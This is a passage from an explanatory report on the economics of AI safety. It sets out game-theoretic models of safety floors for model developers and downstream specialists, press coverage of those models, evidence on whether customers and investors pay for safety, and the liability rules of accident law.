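2. The developer decides whether to take part and, if so, how safe to make its model.
3. The specialist sees the model and decides whether to take part and how much safety to add.
4. The product goes on sale, and the companies divide the revenue.

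If either company withdraws, there is no product and both earn nothing. The companies may agree on how to divide the revenue before they know the rule, or bargain over it afterward.

Let *x* be the safety of the developer's model and *y* the safety of the final product, which cannot be lower than *x*. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue *r*, because customers pay more for a safer product. The developer receives a share δ of the revenue and the specialist receives the rest. Their profits are:

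Developer's profit = δ*ry* − *ax*²

Specialist's profit = (1 − δ)*ry* − *b*(*y* − *x*)²

The numbers *a* and *b* measure how expensive safety work is for each company. Costs are quadratic, so doubling the amount of safety work quadruples its cost. A floor *X* on the developer requires *x* to be at least *X*, and a floor *Y* on the specialist requires *y* to be at least *Y*. Both companies always comply with the floors that apply to them.

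The developer has to predict the specialist's reaction before it can choose, so the solution starts with the last move. The specialist takes *x* as given. Each extra unit of safety earns it (1 − δ)*r* and costs more than the unit before. Without a floor it stops when the next unit would cost as much as it earns, which gives

*y* = *x* + (1 − δ)*r*/(2*b*).

If that falls short of *Y*, the specialist has to raise safety to *Y* or withdraw. It stays as long as its share of the revenue covers its costs, which requires

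*x* ≥ *Y* − √((1 − δ)*rY*/*b*).

The developer then picks the more profitable of two levels, or withdraws if both would lose money. The first is the level that would be best for it without any rule, *x* = δ*r*/(2*a*), if its own floor allows that. The second is the lowest level that satisfies its own floor and keeps the specialist in business.

### A worked example

The table below shows the formulas' results when *r*, *a* and *b* all equal 1 and the companies always split the revenue equally, so δ is 1/2. The rows for no rule and for floors of 0.5 and 1 match worked examples by Laufer and colleagues, and the other rows are new calculations from their formulas.

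| Rule | Safety of the developer's model | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist floor of 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Specialist floor of 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer floor of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer floor of 0.5, specialist floor of 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
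| Developer floor of 1, specialist floor of 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 units of safety. Both would earn more if each added 0.5, as the row with floors of 0.5 and 1 shows. They stop at 0.25 because each pays the whole cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue the work brings in.

### Why a weak floor backfires

A safety floor of 0.49 on the specialist removes the developer's incentive to do its own safety work, even though the product would have reached 0.50 without the rule. Without the rule, if the developer did no safety work, the specialist would still add only its usual 0.25, and the final product would have a safety of 0.25. The developer would then earn 0.125, less than the 0.1875 it earns by doing its part. Under the rule, the specialist has to reach 0.49 even if the developer does nothing. The developer then loses only 0.005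 in revenue and saves the 0.0625 that its safety work would have cost.

The specialist now does 0.24 more safety work and the developer does 0.25 less, so the product is slightly less safe. The specialist's profit almost disappears, while the developer's rises by 31%. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (2026), Laufer compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duty on their suppliers. The suppliers could relax their checks because they would expect every restaurant to do a final inspection.

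In the worked example, the rule backfires when the specialist floor is between 0.375 and 0.5. A developer that does no safety work receives half the revenue from a product that only just meets the floor, or 0.5*Y*. This exceeds its usual profit of 0.1875 only if *Y* is above 0.375. Below 0.375, the developer prefers to carry on as before and the rule has no effect. Above 0.5, final safety equals the floor, which is higher than safety would have been without a rule.

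The damage is greatest at the bottom of this range. Raising the floor from 0.37 to 0.38 would cut final safety from 0.50 to 0.38, a fall of almost a quarter. Raising the floor further would increase safety again, returning it to its old level at a floor of 0.5. A regulator who discovered that a rule had backfired could therefore fix the problem by either repealing the rule or making it stricter.

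Laufer and colleagues also find that when the developer gets more of the revenue, the range of floors that backfire is wider and safety can fall further. With the other numbers unchanged, a rule backfires only for floors between 0.45 and 0.5 if the developer has a 20% share. With an 80% share, it backfires from about 0.30, so safety can fall by almost 40%. A dominant developer that takes most of the revenue is therefore a greater worry than one with little bargaining power.

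Laufer and colleagues prove that a floor on the specialist can backfire in every game of this kind with quadratic costs, provided both companies get some of the revenue. In each case, some floor below the no-rule level of safety makes the product less safe. A floor just below that level costs the developer almost no revenue, however small its share. The money the developer saves by cutting back its safety work does not shrink in the same way as the floor approaches that level, so at some point the saving exceeds the loss.

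A floor on the developer alone cannot backfire in this model, because the developer has to do at least as much as before and the specialist still adds its usual 0.25. Floors on both companies can backfire if the developer's is too low. With a developer floor of 0.1 and a specialist floor of 0.45, for instance, the developer does the minimum and the product reaches only 0.45. In the worked example, a developer floor of 0.25 is enough to prevent backfiring, even though the developer would have done that much without any rule. A legislator who wanted to regulate only medical chatbots could avoid the problem by also forbidding developers to lower their existing standards.

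### Which rule would each company prefer?

A strict floor on the specialist alone works very differently from a weak one. At a floor of 1, if the developer did no safety work, the specialist would have costs of 1 and revenue of 0.5, so it would withdraw and the developer would earn nothing. To keep the specialist in business, the developer raises its model's safety to 0.29, more than it would have done without a rule. The final product is as safe as it would be with floors on both companies.

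This rule makes the products that reach the market as safe as a rule binding both companies would, but the safety work costs 17% more in total, because the specialist does too much of it and each additional unit costs more than the last. The specialist also earns nothing, so any cost that the model leaves out, such as rent or a lawsuit, would drive it from the market. That would justify the earlier worry that safety rules discourage new specialists.

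A rule that binds only the developer has the opposite weakness. In the worked example, the developer withdraws if its floor is higher than about 0.68, and the specialist never adds more than 0.25, so final safety cannot exceed about 0.93. A floor on the specialist, alone or combined with one on the developer, can raise final safety to 2 before the companies withdraw.

If the rule can bind only one company, each would prefer that it bind the other. The developer can earn up to 0.42 if the specialist must meet a floor of about 1.1, and the specialist can earn up to 0.40 if the developer must meet a floor of 0.68. With floors of 0.5 and 1, each earns only 0.25. Laufer and colleagues suggest that rational companies would seek regulation that binds them both, which may help explain why some AI companies call for it. Their model supports that prediction if the only alternative is no rule. If companies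 can also lobby over whom a rule covers, a developer would do better to argue that safety depends on how people use a model, so the law should regulate uses.

### Why a promise is not enough

With floors of 0.5 and 1, each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875, so the two might agree to do 0.5 units of safety work each without a rule. Suppose the developer delivers a model with a safety of 0.5, as agreed. The specialist would earn 0.25 by adding the 0.5 it promised, but 0.3125 by adding only its usual 0.25. It would therefore break the promise, leaving the developer with 0.125. The developer can foresee this, so it never makes the extra effort, and both companies return to 0.25 units of safety work each.

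This resembles the prisoner's dilemma between two rival developers, but here the companies are partners and one moves after the other. A law that binds both removes the specialist's option of stopping early, so the developer can safely do more. The rule therefore acts as a commitment device. In the worked example, it raises the companies' combined profit from 0.375 to 0.5, so together they should be willing to pay up to 0.125 for it.

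Laufer and colleagues prove that such a rule exists whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. It sets the developer's safety floor a small amount, ε, above what the developer would do without a rule, and the final product's floor 2ε above the level it would otherwise reach. Each company pays for ε of extra safety work but shares in the revenue from 2ε. In the worked example, ε is 0.05, the floors are 0.30 for the developer and 0.60 for the final product, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.21.

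The gain lasts only up to a point. If the floors rise in equal steps for both companies, profits peak at floors of 0.5 and 1 and return to their original level at 0.75 and 1.5. Profits are zero at 1 and 2, and stricter floors would end the product.

A law may not be the only way to achieve this. The companies in the model can sign only one type of contract, which gives each a fixed share of the revenue. In the version published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026, Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that other contracts might give better results. For example, the developer could make the specialist pay a penalty if the final product had a safety level below 1. This contract would make regulation unnecessary for this purpose if a court could tell how safe the product was. If a court could not, a regulator might find it equally hard. The argument for a law is therefore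 strongest where a regulator can measure safety better than a court can, or where thousands of specialists would each have to negotiate with the same developer.

### Adding performance

Real companies also spend money on making their products more capable, and this may make safety cheaper or more expensive. The later versions of the paper therefore let each company invest in both. If a company raises performance by *p* and safety by *s*, its cost is

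*up*² + 2*kps* + *vs*²,

where *u* and *v* measure how expensive each kind of work is, and *k* measures how they interact. A positive *k* means that the two get in each other's way, as when a filter that blocks dangerous medical advice also blocks useful answers. A negative *k* means that they help each other.

According to Laufer and colleagues, the backfiring result holds as long as *k* is less than the smallest of √(*uv*), *ur*ₛ/*r*ₚ and *vr*ₚ/*r*ₛ, where *r*ₛ and *r*ₚ are the revenue from a unit of safety and a unit of performance. If *u*, *v*, *r*ₛ and *r*ₚ are all 1, *k* must be less than 1. Within this limit, both companies would do some safety work without a rule. A weak rule can undermine that work, and some weak floor on the specialist will backfire.

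The result about floors that benefit both companies has a similar condition, but it also excludes cases where *k* is strongly negative. If performance and safety strongly reinforce each other, the market may already reward the companies enough for doing both. Tighter rules could still make the product safer, but the companies might not profit from them.

When *k* is 0, the two kinds of work do not affect each other's cost, and backfiring still occurs between 0.375 and 0.5. But the specialist is much better off, because each company earns a further 0.1875 from performance. With a floor of 0.49, the specialist earns about 0.19 instead of 0.0049. This extra profit also lets the developer leave all the safety work to the specialist for floors as high as 0.75, whereas in the simpler game it had to start helping at 0.5.

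In the first version, Laufer and colleagues also tried different values of *k* under each type of rule. When the rule bound only the specialist, the developer put all its effort into performance and left safety to the specialist. As *k* rose, the specialist lost its incentive to improve performance. When the rule bound only the developer and *k* was very high, the roles were reversed. Which company specialises in safety may thus depend on which one the law binds rather than which is better at it.

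So far the companies have had to accept a fixed division of revenue. To find out whether bargaining over the division would prevent backfiring, Laufer and colleagues solved the game with *k* at 0 for 507 combinations of floors, each with 98 divisions of revenue. For each combination, they found the division that the companies would agree on if they maximised the sum of their profits, the product of their profits, or the profit of whichever company earned less. Under each of these methods, at least one combination of floors backfired, and a larger group made both companies better off.

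All 49,686 simulated games use the same costs and the same revenue per unit, so they cover only one example, though in detail. They do show how the two effects compare in size, which the theorems do not. Laufer and colleagues report that backfiring was confined to a narrow set of floors and had modest effects on safety, while a wider set of floors benefited both companies.

In the first version of an illustration, Laufer and colleagues gave one developer three specialist customers in different fields and set the same safety floor of 1.2 for all of them. Two of the specialists ended up with less safe products. A single standard for every use of AI could be strict for a company that would otherwise do little about safety but weak for one that already did a lot. Separate floors for medicine, law and finance would make this less likely, but the regulator would have to know how safe the products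 in each field would be without the rule.

### When would the result fail?

Both main results depend on customers paying for safety. Suppose a unit of safety brings in 0.2 instead of 1, and the simpler game is otherwise unchanged. Without a rule, the product reaches a safety of only 0.1, and a floor on the specialist backfires only if it is between 0.075 and 0.1. The floors that benefit the companies most fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The floors of 0.5 and 1, which previously raised both companies' profits, would now make them abandon the product unless its performance earned enough to pay for the safety work.

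If safety earns companies nothing, a safety rule can't backfire, but the companies won't welcome one either. This matters for medical chatbots because patients have trouble telling a safe one from a dangerous one. Hospitals may be better at it, since they can run their own tests before buying. The model therefore fits a specialist that sells to hospitals better than one that offers free advice to the public.

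The model also has only one developer, so a specialist cannot switch to another. Suppose a second developer offers a model with a safety of 0.25 on the same terms. Under the floor of 0.49, a specialist would earn 0.1875 with that model, but only 0.0049 with a model whose developer had done no safety work. The specialist would switch to the safer model, and the careless developer would lose the revenue that made cutting back worthwhile. Competition could therefore eliminate backfiring in the worked example, if specialists can tell which model is safer and can change suppliers cheaply. Laufer and colleagues leave the effect of competition to future research in their second version, and Tsoy finds no backfiring in a different model.

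Perfect compliance is a strong assumption, because backfiring gives the specialist a reason to cheat. Once the developer has stopped its safety work, the specialist earns 0.0049 by meeting the floor of 0.49, but it would earn 0.0625 if it added its usual 0.25 and escaped punishment. The product would then be half as safe as with no rule. The developer would earn 0.125 if the specialist cheated, so it stops its safety work only if it thinks the specialist is at least 52% likely to comply. Poor enforcement therefore makes backfiring less likely but more harmful when it occurs.

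The formulas also treat safety work by the two companies as interchangeable. Laufer points out in Fast Company Middle East that a medical software company cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the underlying model, and that the developer cannot foresee every clinical use. If the specialist could not make up for what the developer left out, the result would depend on the regulator's test. If the test detected the inherited weaknesses, the product would stay off the market until the developer fixed them, so the developer would have no reason to cut back. If the test missed them, the developer could save money while the product appeared to meet the standard, and the loss of safety could be much larger than the formulas predict.

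In the model, the specialist can add safety but never reduce it. A footnote in the second version of Laufer and colleagues' paper cites research finding that fine-tuning for performance can weaken a model's safeguards, especially when its weights are open. If a specialist can undo the developer's work, a safety floor for the developer alone protects patients less than it appears to in the table. That strengthens the argument for also testing the final product.

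Perhaps the most important omission is harm to people outside the deal. Floors of 0.5 and 1 are best for the two companies, but the public may need stricter ones. Suppose each unit of safety also spares other people harm worth 0.5. The best level of final safety for everyone together is then 1.5 instead of 1. With floors of 0.75 and 1.5, each company earns 0.1875, the same as without a rule. If the harm is worth 1 per unit, the best level is 2, and the companies earn nothing. As in the game between two rivals, the companies may therefore have good reason to oppose the rule that is best for the public.

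Laufer and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say their theorems prove that backfiring and mutual benefit can occur, and warn against reading them as policy recommendations or as observations about current AI policy. They did not fit the numbers to any real company or law. The model also cannot show whether a government should use taxes, liability or some other instrument. The mechanism is still plausible, because it requires only that the developer knows about the specialist's duty and can save money by relying on it. The paper does not test whether any developer has done so.

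### What the press made of it

Press accounts of the published paper left out several of these conditions. Yildirim (2026), in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, reported that regulation must be strict and target developers to achieve true safety. Yildirim writes in the text that weak rules "may" backfire, but the headline drops the qualification. In the paper, a weak floor is one at or below the level of safety that the companies would reach anyway, and many such floors have no effect. In the worked example, every specialist floor below 0.375 has no effect, and these make up three-quarters of the weak floors.

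There is also a limit to how strict the rules should be, since floors above 1 and 2 would leave no product to regulate. Safety doesn't always require a rule for developers, because a specialist floor of 1 alone achieves as much safety as the two floors together, although it leaves the specialist with no profit.

Yildirim names third-party audits among the measures that developers tend to cut when the law regulates only their customers. The model contains no audits, only a general quantity of investment in safety, although the claim reads like a report of what companies have done. The article also explains the prisoner's dilemma as a problem of not knowing what the other player will choose. But in this game the specialist sees exactly what the developer has done before choosing, and the developer can predict the specialist's response with certainty. Better communication would not help them,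 because they have no way to bind the specialist to an agreement.

PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*, which draws on Yildirim's article, says that regulation can make technology less safe if it is poorly targeted or not strict enough. In the model, this happens only when both conditions hold. A weak rule that binds only the developer never makes the product less safe, and neither does a strict rule that binds only the specialist, as long as the product stays on the market. A legislator who read only the press coverage might reject a modest rule for developers for fear that it would backfire, although in this model such a rule prevents backfiring.

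## Do customers and prices push developers towards safety?

A developer can make money by preventing accidents even if it never pays for them. Suppose a company sells hospitals a medical chatbot built on the developer's model, and expects the chatbot's mistakes to cost it $1 million a year in compensation and lost contracts. If a safer model would cut that to $400,000, the company would pay up to $600,000 a year more for it. If the company and the developer split the saving equally, the developer earns an extra $300,000 a year from this customer.

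*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this argument mathematically, with one developer and several competing specialists. Laufer and colleagues assumed that a safer product brings in more revenue. In Tsoy's model, the developer gains from safety because it reduces the cost of accidents, and the developer gets part of the saving through the fee it charges.

### From accident costs to a higher fee

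The developer first decides how much safety data to collect and train its model on. Each specialist then bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model. Next, the specialists choose how much safety data of their own to add, and finally they compete for customers. Only the specialists face fines or reputational damage when accidents happen. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

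A specialist's cost for each sale is

*c* = *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β.

- *n* is the number of safety examples the developer collects, and *k* is the number the specialist adds.
- ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's general examples carry over to the specialist's field. If ρ is 0.5, 400 of the developer's examples are as useful as 20 of the specialist's own.
- *b* measures how much a shortage of safety data costs the specialist. Higher fines for accidents raise it.
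- β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as the data grows.
- *a* is the cost that would remain with unlimited safety data. It includes ordinary running costs and any accidents that more data cannot prevent.

If *b* is $1 and β is 1, the shortage of data adds 10 cents to the cost of each sale when the model has 10 useful examples, and 1 cent when it has 100. Tsoy bases this relationship on research into scaling laws, which describe how an AI model's errors decline as its training data grows. Each additional example prevents fewer accidents than the one before.

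Each specialist adds data until another example would cost more than it saves. This happens at a target level of

*k* + *n*^ρ = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is what an example costs the specialist, and *A* is the profit it loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit. If the developer does more, the specialist does correspondingly less. If the developer's work alone exceeds the target, the specialist adds nothing.

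### Who does too little, and who does too much

Suppose 40 specialists each have a target of 100, ρ is 0.5, and an example costs 1 unit whoever collects it. If the developer collects 100 examples, they count as 10 towards each specialist's target, so each specialist collects another 90 itself. If the developer collected 400, they would count as 20, and each specialist would need only 80 more. The extra 300 examples would cost the developer 300 units and save the specialists 400 in total, so the industry would be better off by 100.

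The developer still stops at 100. If it has half the bargaining power, it receives half the saving, or 200, which does not cover its cost of 300. The specialists would pay it more as a group, but each of them negotiates alone and would benefit from the extra data even if only the others paid for it. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem.

The type of fee also affects how many examples the developer collects. The figures above assume a flat subscription. If the developer instead charges for each unit of text the model processes, every sale costs the specialist more. The specialist then loses customers to its rivals, so it will agree to pay less in total. If the specialists' products are moderately similar, the developer in this example would collect only about 59 examples instead of 100.

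In this example, the developer's underinvestment wastes money without making the products less safe, because the specialists make up the shortfall. With many more specialists, the developer could earn enough from safety work to take every product past the target by itself, and the specialists would then add no further safety.

The specialists have the opposite problem, because a specialist that reduces its accident costs can lower its price and take customers from its rivals. This benefits the specialist but adds no customers to the industry as a whole. With five specialists, moderately similar products and β at 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that each specialist aims for a safety level 53% above the one that would maximise the industry's profit.

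That is too much only from the industry's point of view. Tsoy also calculates the best level for companies and customers together, including customers' gains from cheaper products but not the harm they suffer in accidents. The five specialists fall about 3% short of that level. Counting that harm raises the best level further if more data would prevent most of it. Otherwise, a safer product could do more total harm because it is cheaper to run and so reaches more people.

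Adding competitors doesn't always improve safety either. When more specialists share a market of the same size, each sells less and has less reason to spend on preventing accidents. In the same example, going from two specialists to ten lowers each one's target by a third.

### Floors, fines and subsidies

Tsoy compares several ways of raising safety, assuming that the regulator can enforce them perfectly.

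| Measure | Safety of the final product | Companies' profits | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor on the final product | Rises if the floor is above the specialists' target | Usually fall | Specialists may give up AI if the floor is too strict |
| Floor on the developer's model, enforced by audits | Rises only if the developer's work exceeds the target | Rise in total under a moderate floor, fall under a strict one | The developer may leave the market if the floor is too strict |
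| Higher fines for accidents | Rises | Fall | May slow down |
| Subsidy for specialists' safety data | Rises if specialists are adding data | Rise, at public expense | May speed up |
| Subsidy for the developer's safety data | Rises if specialists are adding none | Rise, at public expense | May speed up |

With the 40 specialists, a floor of 400 examples for the developer would produce the gain of 100 that bargaining failed to achieve. It would not make the products safer, because each specialist would cut its own data from 90 to 80. To improve safety, the floor would have to exceed 10,000 examples, at which point the developer would be spending 10,000 to save its customers 4,000. A floor of 120 on the final product would raise safety directly, but each specialist would spend 20 more on data and gain at most about 17 from fewer accidents.

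If β is 1, a fine that doubled *b* would have the same effect on safety as a subsidy that paid half the cost of specialists' data. Either would raise the target from 100 to about 141, but companies would pay the fine, while taxpayers would fund the subsidy. A government worried about slow adoption might therefore prefer the subsidy, although it would be paying companies to prevent accidents that they cause.

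In an appendix, Tsoy considers what happens when the developer is also liable for accidents. If the law only moves part of the existing liability from the specialists to the developer, the developer raises its fees to match and nobody's safety work changes. This result holds only if the contract also sets how much safety work the specialist will do. Adding liability to what specialists already bear raises safety if more data can prevent most of the accidents. If more data can't, the added cost mainly makes the business less profitable and gives everyone less reason to invest.

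### Why a weak floor does not backfire here

Tsoy finds no backfiring, partly because specialists in that model fill the gap the developer leaves, up to their target, even without a floor. A floor below that target therefore changes nothing. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist fills the gap only when there is a floor.

When the floor is higher, it matters when the companies agree the fee. In Tsoy's model, they agree it after the developer has done its safety work. If the developer cuts back on that work, its customers have to spend more on data, so they pay it a lower fee. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree how to share the revenue before the developer does its safety work, so it can pass the work on to its customers and keep its share.

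Which description is more accurate probably depends on the customer. A large hospital group might test a model before agreeing on a price, while a small start-up may have to accept the developer's standard terms without knowing how much safety work went into the model. If specialists can't tell which models are safer, they won't pay extra for them, and the developer loses the incentive that Tsoy describes.

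Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that decline predictably as data grows. The mechanism would be weak against catastrophes, since a travel agency has little reason to pay to prevent a disaster whose harm would fall almost entirely on others. Tsoy also assumes that more safety data never makes a product less useful and that there is only one developer. An appendix argues that with several developers and some switching costs, fees would fall but safety investment would stay the same.

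### Competition policy and cheaper computing

Governments can also change how specialists compete, or make it cheaper for them to improve their products. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* examines both with a model of one developer and two specialists. The model covers product quality in general, so it applies to safety only to the extent that customers treat safety as part of quality.

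Each specialist pays the developer a fee for fine-tuning and another each time a customer uses the product. It also pays to clean the data it uses, and more data makes the product better. The developer sets its prices first, then the specialists choose how much data to use, and finally they compete for customers.

A government can strengthen price competition, for example by banning hidden fees. This lowers prices but can also lower quality. An improvement that costs $7,000 and would attract 1,000 customers is worth making if the specialist earns $10 from each customer, but not if competition has cut that to $5. The developer partly offsets the drop in quality by charging less for fine-tuning. Users gain overall if computing or data cleaning is expensive, because quality then has less room to fall, and they are worse off if both are cheap.

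Competition on quality works better for users. Specialists then use more data, and users always gain. A government can encourage such competition by making companies tell the truth about their products, as the US Federal Trade Commission did when it acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer".

Under a computing subsidy, the government pays part of the developer's fine-tuning costs. The developer lowers its price, specialists use more data and the products improve. Beijing covers up to 30% of companies' computing costs and Shenzhen up to 50%. Users always benefit, but their benefit exceeds the public cost only if computing and data cleaning are fairly cheap and the subsidy is not too generous. If data cleaning is expensive, specialists do not use much more data even when computing is cheap.

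| Policy | Users | Developer | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| More price competition | Gain if costs are high, lose if they are low | Loses if quality competition is strong, otherwise gains | May gain or lose |
| More quality competition | Gain | Gains | Lose |
| Computing subsidy | Gain, but by more than the public cost only if costs are low | Gains | Gain unless computing is expensive |

Medical data is expensive to prepare, so these results favour price competition over subsidies for medical chatbots. The paper's policy discussion contradicts its propositions by recommending subsidies over price competition for health care. As computing becomes cheaper, subsidies should become more worthwhile and price competition less so.

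The result on quality competition is the most useful for safety. Requiring developers to publish how often each medical chatbot misses an emergency would be a policy of this kind, and specialists would probably oppose it because it would reduce their profits. Without this information, stronger competition might lead them to improve only what patients can already judge.

### What consumers pay for

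Both models work only if someone in the chain is willing to pay for a better product. The evidence on whether consumers are is mixed, and much of it concerns privacy or trust rather than safety.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each made six choices between two imaginary subscriptions that differed in price and in how they treated the user's conversations. The choices implied that users would pay $11.20 a month to stop people at the company from reading their conversations ($15.24 for highly sensitive tasks), $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of the model's training data.

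These amounts are large compared with what people have actually done. More than 80% of users said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% did not know whether their assistant's maker trained models on what they typed. Users who did know took more steps to protect themselves, and knowing predicted those steps better than worry did. If the same is true of safety, publishing test results might do more than warning people about the risks. But only 32% of ChatGPT's users were on any paid plan, so most could reward a safer product only by choosing it over a rival.

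A reputation for trustworthiness doesn't guarantee a large market share. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% trusted Claude more. Yet 58% of all users relied mainly on ChatGPT and 7% on Claude. Of the people who used Claude, 76% placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of those who had only heard of it. Zou cannot tell whether using Claude made people trust it or whether people who already trusted it chose to use it. If use led to trust, a developer would have to attract customers in some other way before its trustworthiness could help keep them.

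Trust seems to affect whether people are willing to pay for AI. According to *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of AI agents, people with greater trust in AI were more likely to be willing to pay something each month (odds ratio 1.52). Among those willing to pay, trust was not significantly related to the amount. The median for help with medicine and physical health was $5 a month. A developer might therefore gain more from safety by attracting new customers than by charging existing ones more.

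Some safety measures also drive customers away. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people, mostly from online technology communities, about the AI assistants they used. Their two most common frustrations were false answers and content filtering. Complaints about false answers give developers a reason to make their models more reliable, but complaints about filtering give them a reason to loosen their safeguards. Some users chose xAI's Grok for its permissive content policy. More than 80% used at least two assistants, so they could easily try another if one refused a request. The sample probably overstates how readily ordinary people switch.

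How an assistant refuses affects how users react. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that users reacted worst to a flat refusal and least badly to an answer that met part of the request. In an experiment, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that explaining occasional refusals raised users' satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. But these users' average satisfaction across all answers was still slightly lower than that of users who got no refusals. Developers can make safeguards less irritating with little effort, but users probably still won't like them.

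### Business buyers and investors

Tsoy's argument concerns businesses that buy models, and the evidence on them is thinner. Awan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, in which 150 technical leaders reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among business customers. Anthropic presents itself as a safety-focused company, but its market share alone cannot show whether those customers chose it for safety or because they preferred Claude for writing code. Contracts would be better evidence, because they could show whether a buyer paid more for a safety guarantee or demanded test results before signing, but companies often keep them confidential.

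Prices provide weak evidence that the market rewards safety. *Lumen-bench* (2026) tested models that can operate other software and grouped them by price. The most expensive group had the lowest median rate of harmful actions. However, each group contained only six to nine models, rates varied widely within groups, and harm did not fall steadily as price rose. Expensive models are also usually more capable, so buyers may be paying for capability and getting safety along with it.

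Investors could reward safety even if customers did not, provided accidents reduced a company's value. In the United States, listed companies must report risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with 1,901 incidents in which AI caused harm. The company's reports covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, and for 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

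This is what one would expect if companies attend mainly to harms that cost them money. The same explanation fits online fraud, where companies had not disclosed the relevant risk in 42% of cases. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the victims bear most of the loss and that American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. But the study measures what companies reported, not what the incidents cost them. It also leaves out companies that were not filing such reports, including OpenAI, which had more recorded incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

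One result fits poorly with Tsoy's assumption that accident costs fall on the companies that deploy AI. Companies that only supplied the AI system had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents, compared with 24% for companies that only deployed it. Deployers may have relied on general warnings about faulty products, so the gap may not mean they overlooked the risk. If they did overlook it, they are unlikely to be paying developers extra to reduce it.

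Jiang and colleagues, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that type of risk. This suggests that incidents can affect a company's value, but it doesn't show that the losses are large enough to change what the company spends on safety. Some companies have made expensive changes after an incident. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts and the press.

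## Can liability, insurance and independent auditors make safety pay?

Courts can make a company pay for harm that its customers and investors overlook, but the prospect of compensation also affects how careful users are. A medical chatbot is more likely to give a bad answer if the patient leaves out a symptom, so a good legal rule would encourage both the patient and the developer to be careful.

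### How liability divides care

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) compares two basic rules. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court's standard, known as due care. Shavell judges each rule by the total cost of accidents, which is the expected harm plus what everyone spends on care.

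Suppose a developer offers a medical chatbot directly to users, and there is a 10% chance of a harm of 100. The developer can halve that chance at a cost of 2, and the user can halve it at a cost of 1.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Developer only | 2 | 5% | 5 | 7 |
| User only | 1 | 5% | 5 | 6 |
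| Both | 3 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 5.5 |

It is best for both to take care, but only some legal rules lead to that outcome.

| Rule | Who takes care | Developer's cost | User's cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | User only | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Strict liability | Developer only | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Strict liability, but careless users get nothing | Both | 4.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Negligence | Both | 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

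Without liability, the user bears all the harm and spends 1 on care to avoid an expected loss of 5, while the developer has nothing to gain from care. Under strict liability, the developer spends 2 to save 5, and the user has no financial reason to be careful because they will recover the full 100 after an accident. The total cost is higher than with no liability because the developer's care costs more than the user's.

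Under negligence, the developer spends 2 because that frees it from liability. The user then bears any remaining harm, so they spend 1 to save 2.5. Strict liability has the same effect if courts refuse compensation to careless users, a defence called contributory negligence. The user takes care to keep the right to compensation, and the developer spends 2 to save 2.5.

The example probably exaggerates how careless strict liability would make patients. They are unlikely to leave out the symptoms of a stroke because a court would compensate their families. Carelessness is a more realistic problem when the losses are financial, such as when a business lets an AI agent make payments without checking them.

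The last two rules produce the same care, but they require courts to assess different things. Under negligence, a court must compare what the developer did with what it should have done. That is hard when it depends on whether another month of testing would have revealed a flaw in a large model. Under strict liability with the defence, the court has to judge only the user's conduct, which might mean reading a single conversation. In the Florida lawsuit, OpenAI's position that its chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals is partly about what a careful user would have done.

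Negligence also does little to stop a company from releasing a product that is dangerous even when everyone is careful. Suppose the potential victims are outsiders rather than customers, and the chatbot is worth 4 to its developer. Under negligence, the developer releases it because care costs only 2, even though the total cost to everyone is 5.5. Under strict liability with the defence, the developer would face a cost of 4.5, so it would keep the chatbot off the market.

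### When the company cannot pay

All of this assumes that the developer can pay 100. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) argues that a company treats any liability larger than its assets as if it were equal to its assets, because it has nothing more to lose. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

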